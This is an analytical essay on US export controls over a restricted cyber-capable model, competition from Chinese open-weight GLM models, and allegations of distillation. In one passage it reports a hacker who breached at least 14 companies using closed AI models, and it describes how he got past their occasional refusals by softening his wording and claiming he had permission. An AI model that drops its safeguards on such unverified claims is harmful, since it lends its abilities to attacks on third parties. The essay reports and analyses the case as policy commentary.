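Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts thought the order and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said developers abroad increasingly saw that "relying solely on proprietary, US-based API models carries significant risk". The Japanese company Sakana AI was already selling a system, Fugu Ultra, that switches to other models when one becomes restricted. SC Media reports that the company advertised it as free of "the risk of export controls".

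Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on a Saturday, which companies rarely do. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought Z.ai was taking advantage of a feeling that Anthropic was hostile to open science. But the grievance he described was about hidden safeguards that Anthropic itself had chosen to apply to AI researchers.

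Price is another obvious explanation for the switch to Chinese models. Geo News reported that GLM-5.2 costs about a sixth as much to run as the leading closed American models. The Journal article that ZeroHedge relied on said that use of Chinese models had surged as businesses tried to control their costs, which is a different reason from the one ZeroHedge gave. It is hard to separate the two causes using June usage figures, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline, and customers could not choose between the two models until Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

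The evidence that this seriously harmed American companies is even weaker. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and many American businesses, particularly in banking and cybersecurity, still avoided Chinese models because of data security concerns. A more plausible lasting harm is that foreign customers now plan for another order restricting access.

### What officials said

Among people close to the administration, David Sacks came closest to making ZeroHedge's argument. On a podcast in late June, after leaving his post as President Trump's AI adviser, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" and said the country could not risk slowing its companies down, Geo News reported. Fable 5 was offline at the time, and he compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, not with Mythos. He cited the model rather than the Journal's report. No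 serving official appears to have cited the report in public.

There is no evidence that the report led to Fable 5's return, either. The Commerce Department had already let some organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, apparently the day the Journal published its story. SC Media says the government lifted the controls after Anthropic's models received additional safeguards.

### Whether restricting Mythos still served a purpose

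On the same Friday, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren argued on the legal site Lawfare that governments could not keep dangerous models from attackers, and called the attempt "an unwinnable battle" (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by making government and private systems harder to attack.

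Uren did not mention GLM-5.2, so his argument doesn't depend on the Journal's claim. One of his examples was Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January. An independent evaluation had found it competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. His main example was a hacker in Ethiopia. OALABS Research discovered from files on a server the hacker was using that he had broken into at least 14 companies. He gave an AI vague instructions, and it did most of the technical work. Uren thought the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model people can run themselves.

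The hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down his wording, repeated that he had permission, and carried on. Uren concluded that a provider can't tell a criminal from a legitimate tester without knowing the user's intent. That is a good argument against relying on filters, but it also supports checking who customers are, which is how Anthropic limits access to Mythos.

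The case shows that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. It provides little evidence about the harder work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and Uren accepted that attackers could not yet ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself. Calling the restriction moot is therefore too strong. Even if the ability will spread anyway, a restriction can give defenders time to fix their systems, and Uren's own proposal depends on that time.

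Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) went further than Uren, claiming that GLM-5.2 had matched or approached American models on the "exact class of cybersecurity capability that justified the ban". The article relied on two security evaluations, evidently Semgrep's and Graphistry's, and neither tested exploit-building. Its sounder point is a legal one, that officials designed export rules around physical goods such as chips, which have serial numbers and pass through places that inspectors can visit. A file of model weights has no serial number and doesn't pass through such places, and once people have copied it, no order can get it back.

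Drew Dennison of Semgrep made the same point more carefully to SC Media, saying that people wrongly assume that restricting access contains the wider risk, when "gating the frontier doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere". But he also said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits. If he is right on both points, restricting Mythos doesn't stop attackers from using GLM-5.2, but it does deny them Mythos's greater ability to build exploits.

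Srinivas Mukkamala, chief executive of the security company Securin, thought the delay was too short to matter, telling SC Media that "what's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks". But Opus 4.6, the model CAISI found closest to GLM-5.2 in cyber ability, had come out about four months earlier. That may be enough time to repair a lot of important software, though probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

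Mowshowitz called the Journal's headline false but agreed with part of the policy ZeroHedge drew from it. He wanted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale as soon as possible, partly because he thought they would improve security overall. But he wrote that releasing Mythos to the public would still be "a serious error". Mythos found and chained flaws by itself, and he thought no known way of prompting Fable 5 could make it do the same.

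This position depends heavily on Fable 5's safeguards because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. If someone found a reliable way around the classifiers, selling Fable 5 would be much like selling Mythos 5.

In the autumn, after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He thought GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of harm. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He now expected an expensive period of repairs.

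One weakness in his comparison is that Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for more than four months before attackers could download GLM-5.3. A calm September could mean that the danger was always exaggerated, or that this head start worked. The October disclosures are just as ambiguous, because defenders may have found a disclosed flaw before anyone exploited it.

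### Selling chips while withholding models

Saif Khan worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration and is now at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He told the Journal, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it was "a gift to China" for the United States to ban Fable while selling Chinese companies the chips they would need to build an equivalent. He also wanted the United States to use Mythos and similar models as much as possible to strengthen its defences while it could.

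The chips he meant probably included Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running large models. In January 2026 the US government reopened a way to license H200 sales to China, while Congress grew more interested in restricting cloud access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described these moves as mixed signals about Washington's goals.

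*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the American think tank IAPS, puts the limit on permitted sales at the equivalent of about 900,000 H200s, roughly two years of Chinese chip production. The chips would also be better than China's own. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's newest AI chip still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and the H200 is an improved H100.

*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a podcast episode released ten days before the Journal's story, included the same complaint as Khan's, that Canadians could not use American models while chips could go to China.

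None of this requires GLM-5.2 to match Mythos. Khan, the Journal's own expert, advised the United States to use Mythos for defence "while it can", which assumes that the country still has the lead that the headline denied. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency started scanning government systems with Mythos shortly after the controls ended, according to Reuters reporting that SC Media cites.

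How long the opportunity would last was uncertain. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives two forecasts of when a Chinese model would reach Mythos's level: the end of 2026, from Z.ai's founder, and February 2027, from IAPS. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, before either date.

### The allegation that Z.ai copied American models

If GLM-5.2 got its ability from American models, it would be a different kind of evidence about China's progress. Axios reported that Graphistry's researchers suggested it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. For example, a developer could have Claude check the code of thousands of websites for flaws like the one on the clinic's website, then train a new model to imitate its answers.

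Axios gave no evidence for the allegation, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. Part of the allegation is doubtful because Anthropic began selling Opus 4.8 only in May, which left Z.ai a few weeks to collect answers and train on them before releasing GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Z.ai could more easily have used older versions of Claude.

In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz offered some evidence for that broader suspicion. GLM-5.2 often identified itself as Claude and had a recognisable "Claude voice", and he said he would be very surprised if Z.ai had not relied heavily on Claude Opus.

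*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a more systematic test in July, found a weaker pattern. When researchers asked GLM-5.2 what it was, without any other instructions, it identified itself as GLM all ten times. When they told it that it was Claude, it used an honesty phrase typical of Claude in 42% of answers, up from 12%. It also overdid the imitation, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of answers, compared with 1% for the Claude model they tested. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.2 had learned a Claude character, but said that this did not prove distillation.

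The model could have picked up some of that character from ordinary web pages, since the internet contains a lot of text by or about Claude. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a Qwen model started calling itself Claude after training on Claude's answers, but suggests that the effect depends partly on what a model has already learned from the web. What a model calls itself also doesn't show where it learned to find software flaws.

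People who make these allegations often assume that a copy must be worse than the original. According to a White House memorandum of 23 April, models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The security researcher Noah Lebovic disagreed the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026). His main example was GLM-5.1, which he had tested on ten scenarios that required a model to find and exploit a real vulnerability, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the model from which it was allegedly copied.

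The vulnerabilities were not public, so GLM-5.1 is unlikely to have memorised them. But there were only ten scenarios, outsiders can't check them, and Lebovic warned that they did not cover the full range of the models' abilities. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. His result is relevant to distillation only if Z.ai copied Opus 4.6, which he treated as an allegation.

If Z.ai did depend on American models' answers, restricting access to the best models could slow Chinese developers as well as attackers, a benefit ZeroHedge left out of its argument. Chip controls alone would not stop the copying. Banning foreign users would be a crude way to prevent it, since a company can collect answers through other people's accounts. Identity checks and filters that detect bulk copying would be better suited. Mowshowitz also thought that distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is, especially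 if Chinese companies can no longer copy the top models.

Lebovic's argument suggests that such controls are less effective, because withholding the best model may not limit how good the copies can become. GLM-5.3 provides some support for this. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for it well above those CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two models Graphistry had named. Z.ai could have learned from the newer GPT-5.6 by then, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the improvement to training that rewarded the model for finding flaws, which doesn't require another company's answers.
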